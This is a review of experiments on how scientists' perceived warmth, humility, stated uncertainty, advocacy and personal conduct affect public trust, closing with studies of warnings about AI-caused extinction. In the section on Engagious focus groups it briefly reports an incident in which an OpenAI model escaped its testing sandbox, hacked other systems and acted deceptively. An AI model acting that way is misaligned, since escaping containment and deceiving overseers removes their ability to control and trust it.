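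Professional entertainers seem to face a similar trade-off. Ruzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Reif and colleagues that compared clips of scientists in television interviews with clips of YouTube science presenters. When the subject was physics, viewers found the YouTube presenters more entertaining and easier to understand but less competent. They rated the two groups about equally for integrity and benevolence.

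### Humility and admitting mistakes

Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke et al., 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. The researchers preregistered their plans for all five. The first study found that people who see scientists as humbler also trust them more. In the next three, participants read about a scientist described as either high or low in intellectual humility, and each time they rated the humble scientist as more trustworthy.

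This is one of the better-supported techniques because three experiments found the same result, although a single team ran them all. A scientist low in intellectual humility is arrogant, so the gap between the two descriptions may partly be a penalty for arrogance. A scientist who already seems reasonably modest might therefore gain little from the technique.

Readers also learned about the scientist's character from the descriptions, whereas real speakers have to convey their own. Koetke told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) that the team didn't yet know how to do this: "Saying that you're so humble is not a very humble thing to do." In the same article, Motta, another researcher, warned that people who hear about a study's "limitations" tend to conclude that the study is bad.

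Criticising one's own past work may be a practical way to show humility. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021), participants read about an invented researcher, Dr Romberg. Self-criticism and a stated intention to do better made Romberg seem more trustworthy and future findings more credible. The integrity score of the corn researcher who admitted an earlier mistake also rose, by 0.32 points, though that gain could have been due to chance.

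A dishonest researcher would prefer to hide a past mistake, so admitting one is some evidence of honesty, whereas anyone can say that future discoveries may change the science. This may be why the admission helps and the remark about future discoveries doesn't, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

### Admitting uncertainty

Many guides to science communication recommend being open about uncertainty, but many scientists fear that this will make them look incompetent. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty. On average, stating uncertainty neither raised nor lowered trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect. The average effect was also null in the seven studies without major methodological flaws.

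*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), an earlier review of 43 articles, separated several kinds of uncertainty. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised perceived credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. An effect that small makes almost no practical difference, so the two reviews largely agree.

People seem to notice uncertainty but let it lower their trust in the information more than their trust in the person. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) combined four experiments and found that giving a range around a figure lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a later experiment with 10,519 people, in which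 a range around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

#### What the average might hide

*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which admitting uncertainty raised perceived integrity but lowered perceived competence, at least for some people. In one study it describes, 66% of participants thought a source seemed more honest for discussing uncertainty. A single trust score can hide these effects because the gain in integrity offsets the loss in competence.

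How people respond to a scientist's uncertainty may also depend on what they already believe. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people trust a source less when it casts doubt on evidence they agree with. If so, a scientist who hedges a warning risks annoying people who are already worried, while sceptics should mind it less. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) tentatively suggests that knowledgeable readers trust a writer whose uncertainty matches their own tolerance for it.

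These explanations are plausible, but the 2026 meta-analysis gives them little support. Dries and colleagues looked for circumstances that changed the effect and found none, although 28 studies are not many for such a search. They also criticise the experiments. In some, the comparison message expressed certainty, while in others it didn't mention uncertainty. Most used fictitious situations without a real communicator, so participants had no history with the speaker that could affect their trust.

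The main benefit of admitting uncertainty may come later, when a scientist has to change their advice. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries described an experiment in which a health authority lost less trust when the evidence changed if it had explained the uncertainty beforehand. People who warn about a risk that is hard to estimate probably won't seem warmer right away if they admit the uncertainty, but doing so gives them some protection if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

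### Informing or persuading

Fiske and Dupree advised scientists to share information rather than try to persuade. They reasoned that people trust a speaker less if they suspect a hidden purpose. They based this advice on surveys of how people see scientists, not on an experiment comparing the two approaches.

Later experiments support part of it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones and found no loss of trust from the balanced ones. The *Preregistration* (2026) for a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists reviews several other trials. In one, readers credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. In another, people trusted climate scientists less after a message about the need to change individual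 behaviour or public policy.

So a scientist can avoid pushing a conclusion without losing trust, and may seem more expert for doing so. But this doesn't show that sharing information makes scientists seem kinder or more honest. The gain from two-sided arguments was in perceived expertise, as was the gain for the scientist in the ant video.

The advice is also hard to follow when giving a warning. A geologist can explain how earthquakes happen without wanting anything from the audience, but one who thinks a dam is about to fail wants people to leave the valley, and would seem strange or even callous if they claimed not to mind either way. They can still present the evidence fairly, but they can't avoid having a purpose, so the audience's response depends largely on whether it approves of that purpose.

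### Explaining why you care

One solution might be to state a good motive openly. Some evidence suggests that personal detail helps. In one of the trials that the *Preregistration* reviews, people found scientists more trustworthy after reading short biographies of them, presumably because the biographies made them seem benevolent. The corn researcher who explained how their interest began also gained on both scales, but few people have strong feelings about corn cobs, so the result may not apply to more contentious topics.

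*When research is me-search* (2021) tested whether a researcher's personal motive affects trust on a more divisive subject, veganism. The invented researcher either had a personal connection to the topic or didn't. On average, the connection made no difference to trust, but it raised trust by 0.26 standard deviations among participants who viewed veganism favourably and lowered it by 0.19 among those who viewed it unfavourably.

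One group apparently took the fact about Dr Lohr as a sign of commitment, while the other took it as a sign of bias. A scientist who says "I do this because I care about it" may therefore reassure supporters and confirm opponents' suspicions. Dr Lohr's motive was personal. A prosocial motive, such as wanting to protect other people, might divide an audience less, but it would probably still divide people who disagreed about who needs protecting, or from what.

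Other attempts to win over doubtful audiences have had little success. The *Preregistration* describes an experiment by Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives didn't change how much conservatives trusted scientists. Saffran and colleagues found that their narrative techniques worked about equally well for Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans rated the researcher's integrity lower overall. This is mildly hopeful, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an apolitical subject.

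### Friendlier, or more honest?

The occupation ratings suggest that trust depends more on morality than on sociability, so it matters which of the two a technique improves. Selfies had their largest effect on a single question about how "warm" someone is, which people probably answer mainly by judging friendliness, especially when they are looking at a smile. The effect on the separate trustworthiness question was less than half as large in standard deviations.

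Humility and self-criticism are closer to morality. The Dr Romberg study measured integrity and benevolence together on one scale and expertise on another, a separation the selfie study lacks. More recent work, such as *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, scores trust based on expertise, integrity and benevolence separately. First-person writing falls in between, since Saffran and colleagues' connection scale includes respect for the audience as well as passion for the work.

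Independent teams have properly replicated few of these effects. Jarreau and colleagues first tested their selfies on 162 students and also found that the selfies made scientists seem warmer. The humility result held across three experiments. First-person narration seemed to help in writing but didn't clearly raise trustworthiness on video. The best-replicated finding is that stating uncertainty has no effect on trust.

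Little is known about how long the gains last. The studies of selfies, corn and ants collected ratings immediately after people saw the material. Jarreau and colleagues cite research in which regular contact with women professors and deans changed students' automatic gender stereotypes over about a year. They expect a single exposure to do less, and suggest that following a scientist online for months might do more, but none of these experiments tested that.

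### Twenty messages about climate scientists

A much larger experiment could settle some of these questions. Earlier trials used different samples, scales and comparison messages, so their gains are hard to compare. In April 2026, researchers preregistered a "megastudy", which tests many messages at once against the same control group. According to the *Preregistration*, they plan to recruit 22,000 Americans, with 1,000 for each of 20 messages and 2,000 in a control group that reads about neckties, baseball or dancing.

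The main outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for trust in climate scientists. The Strengthening Trust in Climate Scientists Megastudy's *Research Design* lists its 12 questions, three for each of the qualities scored in the 68-country survey:

- Competence: competent, intelligent, qualified
- Integrity: honest, ethical, sincere
- Benevolence: concerned about people's wellbeing, eager to improve others' lives, considerate of others' interests
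- Openness: open to feedback, willing to be transparent, attentive to others' views

The researchers will also analyse the four qualities separately, which should show whether a message makes climate scientists seem more honest or only cleverer. As in the 68-country survey, no question covers friendliness.

#### Messages about motives

Other researchers proposed the messages, and the study's *Questionnaire* gives the full texts. Kylie Fuller's message is about money. Participants first say how much they agree that climate scientists "are paid to support certain climate policies". They then read that the median salary of environmental scientists is $80,060, similar to that of other researchers at public universities, and that the scientists who work on the US National Climate Assessment are volunteers. They also read that the federal government spent $10.6 billion on climate and clean energy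 research, compared with $52.5 billion on biomedical research.

This directly addresses the suspicion about research money that was fairly common in Fiske and Dupree's small poll, but it could backfire. The median American *household* earned $83,730 in 2024, according to a note in the same questionnaire, so many participants will learn that one scientist earns about as much as their whole family. Scientists with a modest budget could also still exaggerate to get a bigger one.

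In two other messages, scientists describe their aims in nearly opposite ways. Erik van Sebille, an oceanographer, finds the results of climate research "deeply concerning" because he cares about the ocean and people's wellbeing, and wants to help protect them. Douglas Maraun, who studies extreme weather, says his goal is to understand the climate better, not to push a particular message about global warming. He also describes a case in which climate models were wrong. If Fiske and Dupree's advice is right, Maraun's message should do better, at least among sceptics. The Dr Lohr experiment also suggests van Sebille's message might help most with people who already share his concern.

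A fourth message presents climate scientists as neighbours who volunteer in local shelters and send their children to the same schools as everyone else. It also describes how scientists' flood maps helped rescuers during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Under the stereotype content model, this should reduce perceived competition by putting scientists and the audience on the same side.

Some of the messages are more combative. One accuses oil companies of lying about climate change and harassing scientists, and another says that scientists stand with 90% of Americans against the richest 10%. These also present scientists as being on the audience's side, but by naming an enemy, which may alienate people who admire business. Comparing them with the message about neighbours won't isolate the effect of tone, because the content differs too.

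Another message says that insurance companies rely on climate projections and lose money if the projections are wrong. It barely mentions scientists' motives, so a reader who thinks climate scientists are biased can still accept that insurers wouldn't pay for bad forecasts. If this message works better than the ones about caring, a speaker who is seen as lacking warmth might do well to find someone with money at stake who agrees with them.

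The megastudy also includes three AI chatbots, two of which allow a rough comparison of persuading and listening. One is instructed to make the strongest case it can to persuade people to stop distrusting science. The other summarises the person's concern and asks whether the summary is right before responding. Both ultimately try to change the person's mind, so neither follows Fiske and Dupree's advice completely.

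#### What the megastudy could show

The design addresses two of the main gaps in earlier work. About a week after the experiment, the researchers plan to question the control group and the recipients of the five most effective messages again, to see whether the gains last. They will also compare Democrats with Republicans, and people who trusted climate scientists beforehand with people who didn't. In addition to opinions, they will measure whether participants donate real money to the American Meteorological Society and whether they sign up for a climate scientist's newsletter.

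Participants learn at the start that the study is about climate scientists and rate their trust in them before reading anything, so those who then read a flattering article can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The donation is a useful check on this weakness because participants would have to give up money to please the researchers.

The team had not published any results by early December 2026. The study is designed to reliably detect gains as small as 0.15 standard deviations, or about 2.2 points out of 100. Successful messages in a similar megastudy on climate attitudes produced gains of 1 to 4 points. In the 68-country survey, scientists scored higher on competence than on integrity, by the equivalent of 11 points out of 100. A message that raised perceived integrity by 2.2 points without changing perceived competence would close about a fifth of a gap that size.

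## Whether perceived warmth changes belief in scientists' warnings

Making scientists seem warmer does not necessarily make their warnings more convincing, and few experiments have measured whether it changes what people believe, support or do. Most of these experiments are about climate change, with a few on flu and other risks. They suggest that perceived sincerity has some influence on whether people support what a scientist recommends, but that belief in the facts depends more on perceived skill.

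### Multiplying two steps

Researchers often study the two steps with mediation analysis. Suppose a change in presentation raises perceived warmth by *a*, and each extra point of warmth raises belief by *b*. The gain in belief that comes by way of warmth, called the indirect effect, is then:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

The direct effect is any other effect the presentation has on belief, perhaps by explaining the danger more clearly. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

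In an example with invented numbers, a volcanologist records a formal and a friendly version of a warning to a nearby town. The friendly version raises the volcanologist's warmth rating by 0.5 points, so *a* is 0.5. Residents' estimate of the chance of an eruption is 4 percentage points higher for each extra point of warmth they perceive, so *b* is 4. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 4, or 2 percentage points. If the friendly version raises the estimate by 5 percentage points in total, warmth accounts for 40% of the effect.

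Because the formula multiplies the gain in warmth by *b*, even a large gain has no effect on belief if *b* is zero. A share such as 40% can also describe a trivial effect, because the share could be 40% even if the total effect were only half a point.

The weak part of the calculation is *b*. The volcanologist decides at random who sees which version, so the two audiences start out alike and *a* is a fair estimate of the friendly version's effect. But nobody can assign residents a level of warmth to perceive. Some may like scientists and believe warnings because they grew up in a family of geologists (confounding). Others may already fear the volcano and like anyone who agrees with them, in which case belief causes perceived warmth (reverse causation). Either could make *b* look like 4 when warmth has no influence. Researchers can adjust for politics or education, but only for factors they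 measured.

If the true *b* were 1, the friendly version would gain only half a point through warmth, and the other 4.5 points would have some other cause.

### Consensus and perceived skill

The most detailed mediation study of belief in climate change, *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), looks at the message that 97% of climate scientists agree. It argues that people who hear this message learn about the scientists as well as the climate. They may conclude that the scientists are good at finding the truth, or that they are all conspiring.

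The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief from 0 to 100. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who didn't. Skill meant the chance that an unbiased scientist would discover the truth about climate change, and bias meant the chance that a scientist would state a position regardless of the evidence.

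In the control group of 847 people, who read nothing else about scientists, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by 0.24 points. Going from 50% to 99% would therefore raise belief by about 12 points. On average, each extra point also made the scientists in the majority seem 0.15 points more skilled and 0.11 points more biased.

Orchinik and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect on belief came through these views of scientists, and repeated the analysis in two more samples.

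| Sample | People | Share of the effect carried by views of scientists | Skill's part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, control group | 847 | 45% | About 59% |
| CloudResearch | 521 | 40% | 77% |
| Lucid (preregistered) | 1,446 | 9% | 98% |

The paper's abstract gives the share as "up to about 40%", which is close to the top of the range. The preregistered Lucid study gave a much lower figure. Skill accounted for most of the effect in all three samples.

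This favours competence over warmth as the explanation. Skill is a form of competence, while bias is close to a lack of integrity, which is part of the moral side of warmth. If consensus persuaded people mainly by making scientists seem honest, bias should have accounted for most of the indirect effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to warmth, though. Agreement among experts is evidence of their skill, and it made the scientists seem more biased, so the message could hardly show what happens when people become less suspicious of them. The survey also didn't ask whether scientists care about other people. And its estimates of *b* have the usual weakness that participants reported their beliefs and their views of scientists at the same time.

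People also reacted very differently to the same levels of agreement. For about a quarter of the control group, belief tended to fall as agreement rose, and 54% believed less at 99% agreement than at 97%. Changes in how people saw the scientists explained 12% of the variation in these shifts, compared with 7% for a model using age, education, politics and prior trust in university scientists.

#### Two extra paragraphs

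The other 1,698 participants read one of two paragraphs before answering the same questions. The "History" paragraph described the long history and foundations of climate science. The "Institutions" paragraph described how scientific institutions limit bias.

The History paragraph raised the perceived skill of scientists in the majority by about 2.1 points out of 100 and lowered that of dissenters by about the same amount. It also raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points, roughly as much as ten more percentage points of agreement would. The Institutions paragraph raised the majority's perceived skill by about 1.9 points, but its effect on belief was too uncertain to count as a gain.

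Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much, so *a* in the formula was close to zero and the experiment provides little evidence about *b*. This is disappointing, because the Institutions paragraph could have shown whether people believe scientists more when they seem more honest.

### Audiences with less trust

If people learn from scientists only when they trust scientists' motives, a message about scientific consensus should not change the beliefs of those who trust scientists least. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested this in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They showed 10,527 people either an unrelated message, a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, or that same message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis.

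The 97% message worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People with more trust already had a more accurate idea of how far the scientists agree, which left less to correct.

This result is about what people think *scientists* believe. Someone can accept that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think those scientists are wrong or lying. The researchers tested whether trust changed the message's effect on perceived agreement, but not whether it changed the effect on participants' own belief in climate change. So people with low trust in scientists can still learn what the experts say, but their distrust may keep them from accepting it.

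On average, the 97% message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised belief that humans are the main cause of climate change by only 0.10, worry by 0.05 and support for public action by 0.02. Adding the word "crisis" did not further increase belief, worry or support. If a change at each step produces only a fraction as much change at the next, a gain in a scientist's perceived warmth would also have little effect on support for action, because it is at least as many steps away.

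The samples were not representative of the 27 countries. About two-thirds of participants had a degree, and most lived in cities.

### Arguing for a policy

A scientist who recommends a policy gives listeners a reason to suspect a political motive. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment testing whether this reduces scientists' credibility. The 1,235 American participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist (IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*). They then read one of six Facebook posts, which ranged from reporting a recent finding to calling for a specific policy.

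In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a co-author reports that Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. Arguing for lower emissions from coal plants didn't reduce his credibility either. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes that loss as slight. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

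So advocacy alone doesn't seem to make people doubt a scientist. But the experiment was a mild test, since readers saw one post and no opponent attacked it. It also measured credibility rather than belief. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who wasn't surprised by the result, told Eos that whether a credible scientist's statement "actually shift[s] people's attitudes" is "a different question".

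#### Which motives cost credibility

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) used Dr Wilson again in *Controversy matters* to study which motives readers saw in him. They showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article in which he warned about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only the warning, or followed it with a mild or controversial proposal.

The controversial proposal lowered his credibility only on flu, where he wanted to make annual shots compulsory. The drop was 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. On severe weather, a proposal to restrict building near the coast raised his credibility by 0.26 points.

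The flu result is a real example of the mediation formula. The table uses the corrected figures from Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*. The first column of numbers shows how much the call for compulsory shots changed each perceived motive, and the second shows how strongly that motive was associated with credibility.

| Perceived motive | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
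| Serving the public | −0.37 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Informing the public | −0.68 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Weighing scientific evidence | −0.12 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Personal gain | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Political views | 0.54 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Persuading people to act | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Readers thought Wilson was much more political when he wanted compulsory shots, but this barely reduced his credibility, because people who saw him as political found him about as credible as others did. His credibility fell more because he seemed less interested in serving the public. Readers' views of all six motives together account for about half of the 0.38-point drop in his credibility.

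Wanting to persuade people was associated with slightly higher credibility, which is some evidence against Fiske and Dupree's advice that scientists should inform rather than persuade. Beall and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected climate scientists to inform, but raised it among people who expected them to persuade.

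The figure of 0.34 for serving the public is probably too high. The credibility score included ratings of Wilson's "concern for society" and "care for society", which are nearly the same as wanting to serve the public. Beall and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign the motives readers saw, and recommend experiments that manipulate them.

#### Warmer, but no more persuasive

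A recent Dutch experiment measured both a scientist's image and the response to the advice. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article by an invented professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. One version kept to the facts. In the other, the professor also told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned having removed his own. (The lead author also appears in one of the megastudy's messages.)

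The professor who advocated seemed slightly more credible, with the clearest gain in how "sensitive" he seemed. But his readers were no more likely to feel called to make their gardens greener.

Warmth seems to have increased here without increasing influence, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every version, so it rose by at most about 0.2 points. Even if each point of credibility raised the urge to act by half a point, the urge would be expected to rise by only 0.1 points. The researchers could easily have missed an effect that small, especially as they had to analyse people with tiled gardens separately from those whose gardens were already green.

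### Practising what one preaches

Stronger evidence that sincerity matters comes from experiments about climate researchers' own energy use. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine attending a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked how much energy he used at home. In one version he had a modest house and efficient appliances, and in the other a large house, a high energy bill and no efficient appliances.

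On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher scored 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. Some of this difference is built into the measure, because one of its six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. Others asked about his sincerity, his authority on climate science and the quality of his advice, so the score combines judgements of his morality and his competence.

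More importantly, the researcher's energy use at home affected support for his policies. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he wasted energy. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference was only 0.07 points and could be due to chance. The experimenters assigned the two versions at random, so these differences don't depend on an estimate of *b*. The results are among the best evidence that a speaker's apparent sincerity can change what an audience supports.

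The same data show that *b* can be misleading. The wasteful version lowered credibility by about 0.42 points, after adjusting for participants' characteristics. For the carbon tax, *b* was 0.59, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.25 points of support, close to the actual loss. For nuclear power, *b* was 0.94 and the predicted loss is 0.39, nearly twice the actual one. A likely reason is that people who already favoured nuclear power found its advocate more credible. Participants also stated their view of the policy before rating the researcher, which would encourage them to judge him by whether they agreed with him.

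An earlier pair of surveys by the same team had similar results for personal behaviour. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), people were more likely to follow advice about their own energy use if the researcher had a small carbon footprint. Fewer than 30% of the people who found the researcher least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with nearly 90% of those who found the researcher most credible. Much of that gap could reflect differences between the people themselves, because it compares people who judged the researcher differently.

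In a further experiment with 1,772 people, a researcher who used to waste energy but had changed was about as credible as one with a small footprint. Even a partial change, such as fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat, was enough. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) compared expert advocates with neighbours. Attari's summary, *New work*, reports that inconsistency hurt experts much more than neighbours, and that people who lived extremely sustainably were marginally less influential than those who lived moderately sustainably.

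The wasteful researcher may have lost support because he seemed insincere, or because listeners thought that someone who really expected disaster would have bought a more efficient boiler, and concluded that the danger was smaller than he claimed. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It asked participants whether climate change is happening, but the researchers used the answers to help predict support rather than to test whether the big house had weakened belief.

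### When motives should matter most

Warmth should matter most when the audience can't check a claim, as with Dr Varga's warning about the blight. Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, reviewed 124 studies. They describe trust in science as a kind of risk-taking, because most people have no direct access to the methods behind a result and have to judge the source instead.

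Controversy might add to this. If each side of a dispute has a professor, the audience can't use credentials to decide whom to believe, and may instead consider who has something to gain. This would explain why, in the ratings of 45 kinds of scientist, perceived morality predicted trust especially well for climate scientists and economists. It also fits the Dutch experiment, in which readers who were worried about climate change found the advocating professor more credible than the neutral one, while those who weren't worried found him less credible, though this difference was small.

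Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that controversy makes motives matter more. Climate change is contentious in the United States and hardly anyone can check the science, yet Orchinik and colleagues found that skill mattered more than bias. Beall and colleagues' *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* classes marijuana and climate change as controversial, and flu and severe weather as uncontroversial. On that idea, the link between serving the public and credibility should be stronger for the controversial topics. But the corrected figures are practically the same for both pairs, at 0.31 for marijuana and 0.25 for climate change, against 0.34 for flu and 0.24 for severe weather.

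When people can't check a claim, the scientist's skill also matters as much as honesty, because credibility needs both. Belief is presumably limited by whichever quality the audience doubts. In surveys, people rate scientists higher for competence than for integrity, but that doesn't necessarily mean that improving perceived integrity would increase belief more. The survey questions are about whether scientists are qualified, whereas Orchinik and colleagues asked whether scientists could discover the truth about one particular question. For example, someone can be sure that a volcanologist has a doctorate and still doubt that anyone can predict eruptions.

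The effect of warmth may also depend on what listeners are expected to do. The clearest effects of sincerity were on support for policies and on plans to save energy, which both require something of the listener. People may accept a fact from a skilled scientist they don't much like, and still resent it when someone who flies every week tells them to give up flying. That would reconcile Attari and colleagues' results with those of Orchinik and colleagues, but the two teams also used different messages and measured different qualities. A proper test would vary a scientist's apparent skill and honesty separately, then measure both belief in the danger and willingness to act on it.

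## Tests of warnings about AI catastrophe

Several teams have tested how people respond to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and most found at least a small rise in concern. But by early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from an experiment that presents the same extinction warning from different speakers. Most existing tests vary the message, or question people before and after they hear it. They can show whether a warning works, but not how much its effect depends on the speaker's perceived warmth.

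### Three executives and an escaped model

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the consultancy ran in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard scripts about AI risk and turned a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. The findings may be less direct evidence that technology leaders make poor messengers than they first appear.

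The first script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed-off testing environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

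Engagious changed the evidence as well as the messenger and tested only two of the four possible combinations, so its results don't establish whether conservatives distrusted the three men or were responding to the difference in evidence.

| Evidence for the danger | Script cites the executives | Script cites no executives |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion only | Round 1 | Not tested |
| A real incident | Not tested | Round 2 |

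Conservatives might have found the incident just as alarming if Altman had described it, and they might have dismissed a bare warning from a professor. In the second script, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the better-scoring claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction.

Distrust of AI companies alone doesn't explain the political split either. In Morning Consult's polling, Republicans trusted AI brands more than Democrats did, so distrust would have made liberals harder to persuade than conservatives. Conservatives were wary of bureaucracy and accepted government rules only grudgingly, so perhaps they heard the warning as an argument for regulation.

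Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so "fairly convincing" and "sizable" are the consultancy's own judgements. Focus groups are usually small, and their members can influence one another. Engagious also wrote the scripts, and it was looking for a story that would build support for safety rules rather than trying to find out why a script works. A script's success matters less for policy support, however, because participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

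### Asking people before and after

The earliest tests date from the months after ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. It showed each person one news article or video and then asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

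A CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed to do especially well. In the online discussion of the results, one reader credited Hawking's reputation as a genius and said he was less divisive than Elon Musk. Another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also speaks in the clip. The data can't show whether either explanation is right, because only 50 people saw each item and the items differed in many ways, including length and argument.

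The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. The table's last column shows how many people afterwards ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time.

| Item | Rise in extinction estimate (percentage points) | People who ranked AI higher |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 48% |
| CNBC | 9 | 48% |
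| CNN | 9 | 48% |
| *The Economist* | About 8 | 52% |
| Fox News video | About 8 | About 30% |
| Fox News article | About 4 | About 30% |
| *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 | – |

More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News. The Observatory suggests that warnings work better in trusted outlets. That may be true, but trust in the outlet does not explain why one *Time* article had the largest effect on the extinction estimate and the other had one of the smallest. Participants came from Prolific, a survey platform whose members lean liberal, so a conservative audience might have reversed the trust ranking.

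Neither round had a control group, so some of the rise may come from asking participants the same question twice, with an obvious hint in between about the answer the researchers wanted. The results are also dated. Before seeing the warning, only 7% of participants in the first round and 12% in the second named AI as a possible cause of extinction, so the warning was probably new to many of them.

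A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), has the same weakness. It surveyed people before and after they heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

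The audience members had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the only speaker was a co-author of the study. Estimates rose by 12 points among people who knew little about the subject and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who read texts about AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too uncertain to count as an effect.

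### Changing the message

Randomised experiments give better evidence that extinction warnings affect beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others read about its present harms, read about its benefits, or read nothing.

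The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and even people who had just read them thought such a catastrophe was less likely than harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. All the headlines had the same newspaper style, so Hoes and Gilardi can't show whether a different source would have changed the result.

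*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) likewise reports that a text about AI's dangers substantially affected readers' views. The study varied how humanlike the wording made AI sound, but it too did not vary the source.

Changing beliefs is easier than getting people to act. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, worked with partners to test messages meant to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 1,063 Americans, who compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition.

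Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method clearly ranks the messages against each other but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. A message can come last and still persuade people, so the ranking doesn't contradict the experiments in which extinction warnings raised concern. It does suggest that a campaigner with room for only one message should probably choose something other than extinction, at least if the aim is to get signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't vary who delivered the messages, so the ranking can't show whether a more trusted speaker would have helped.

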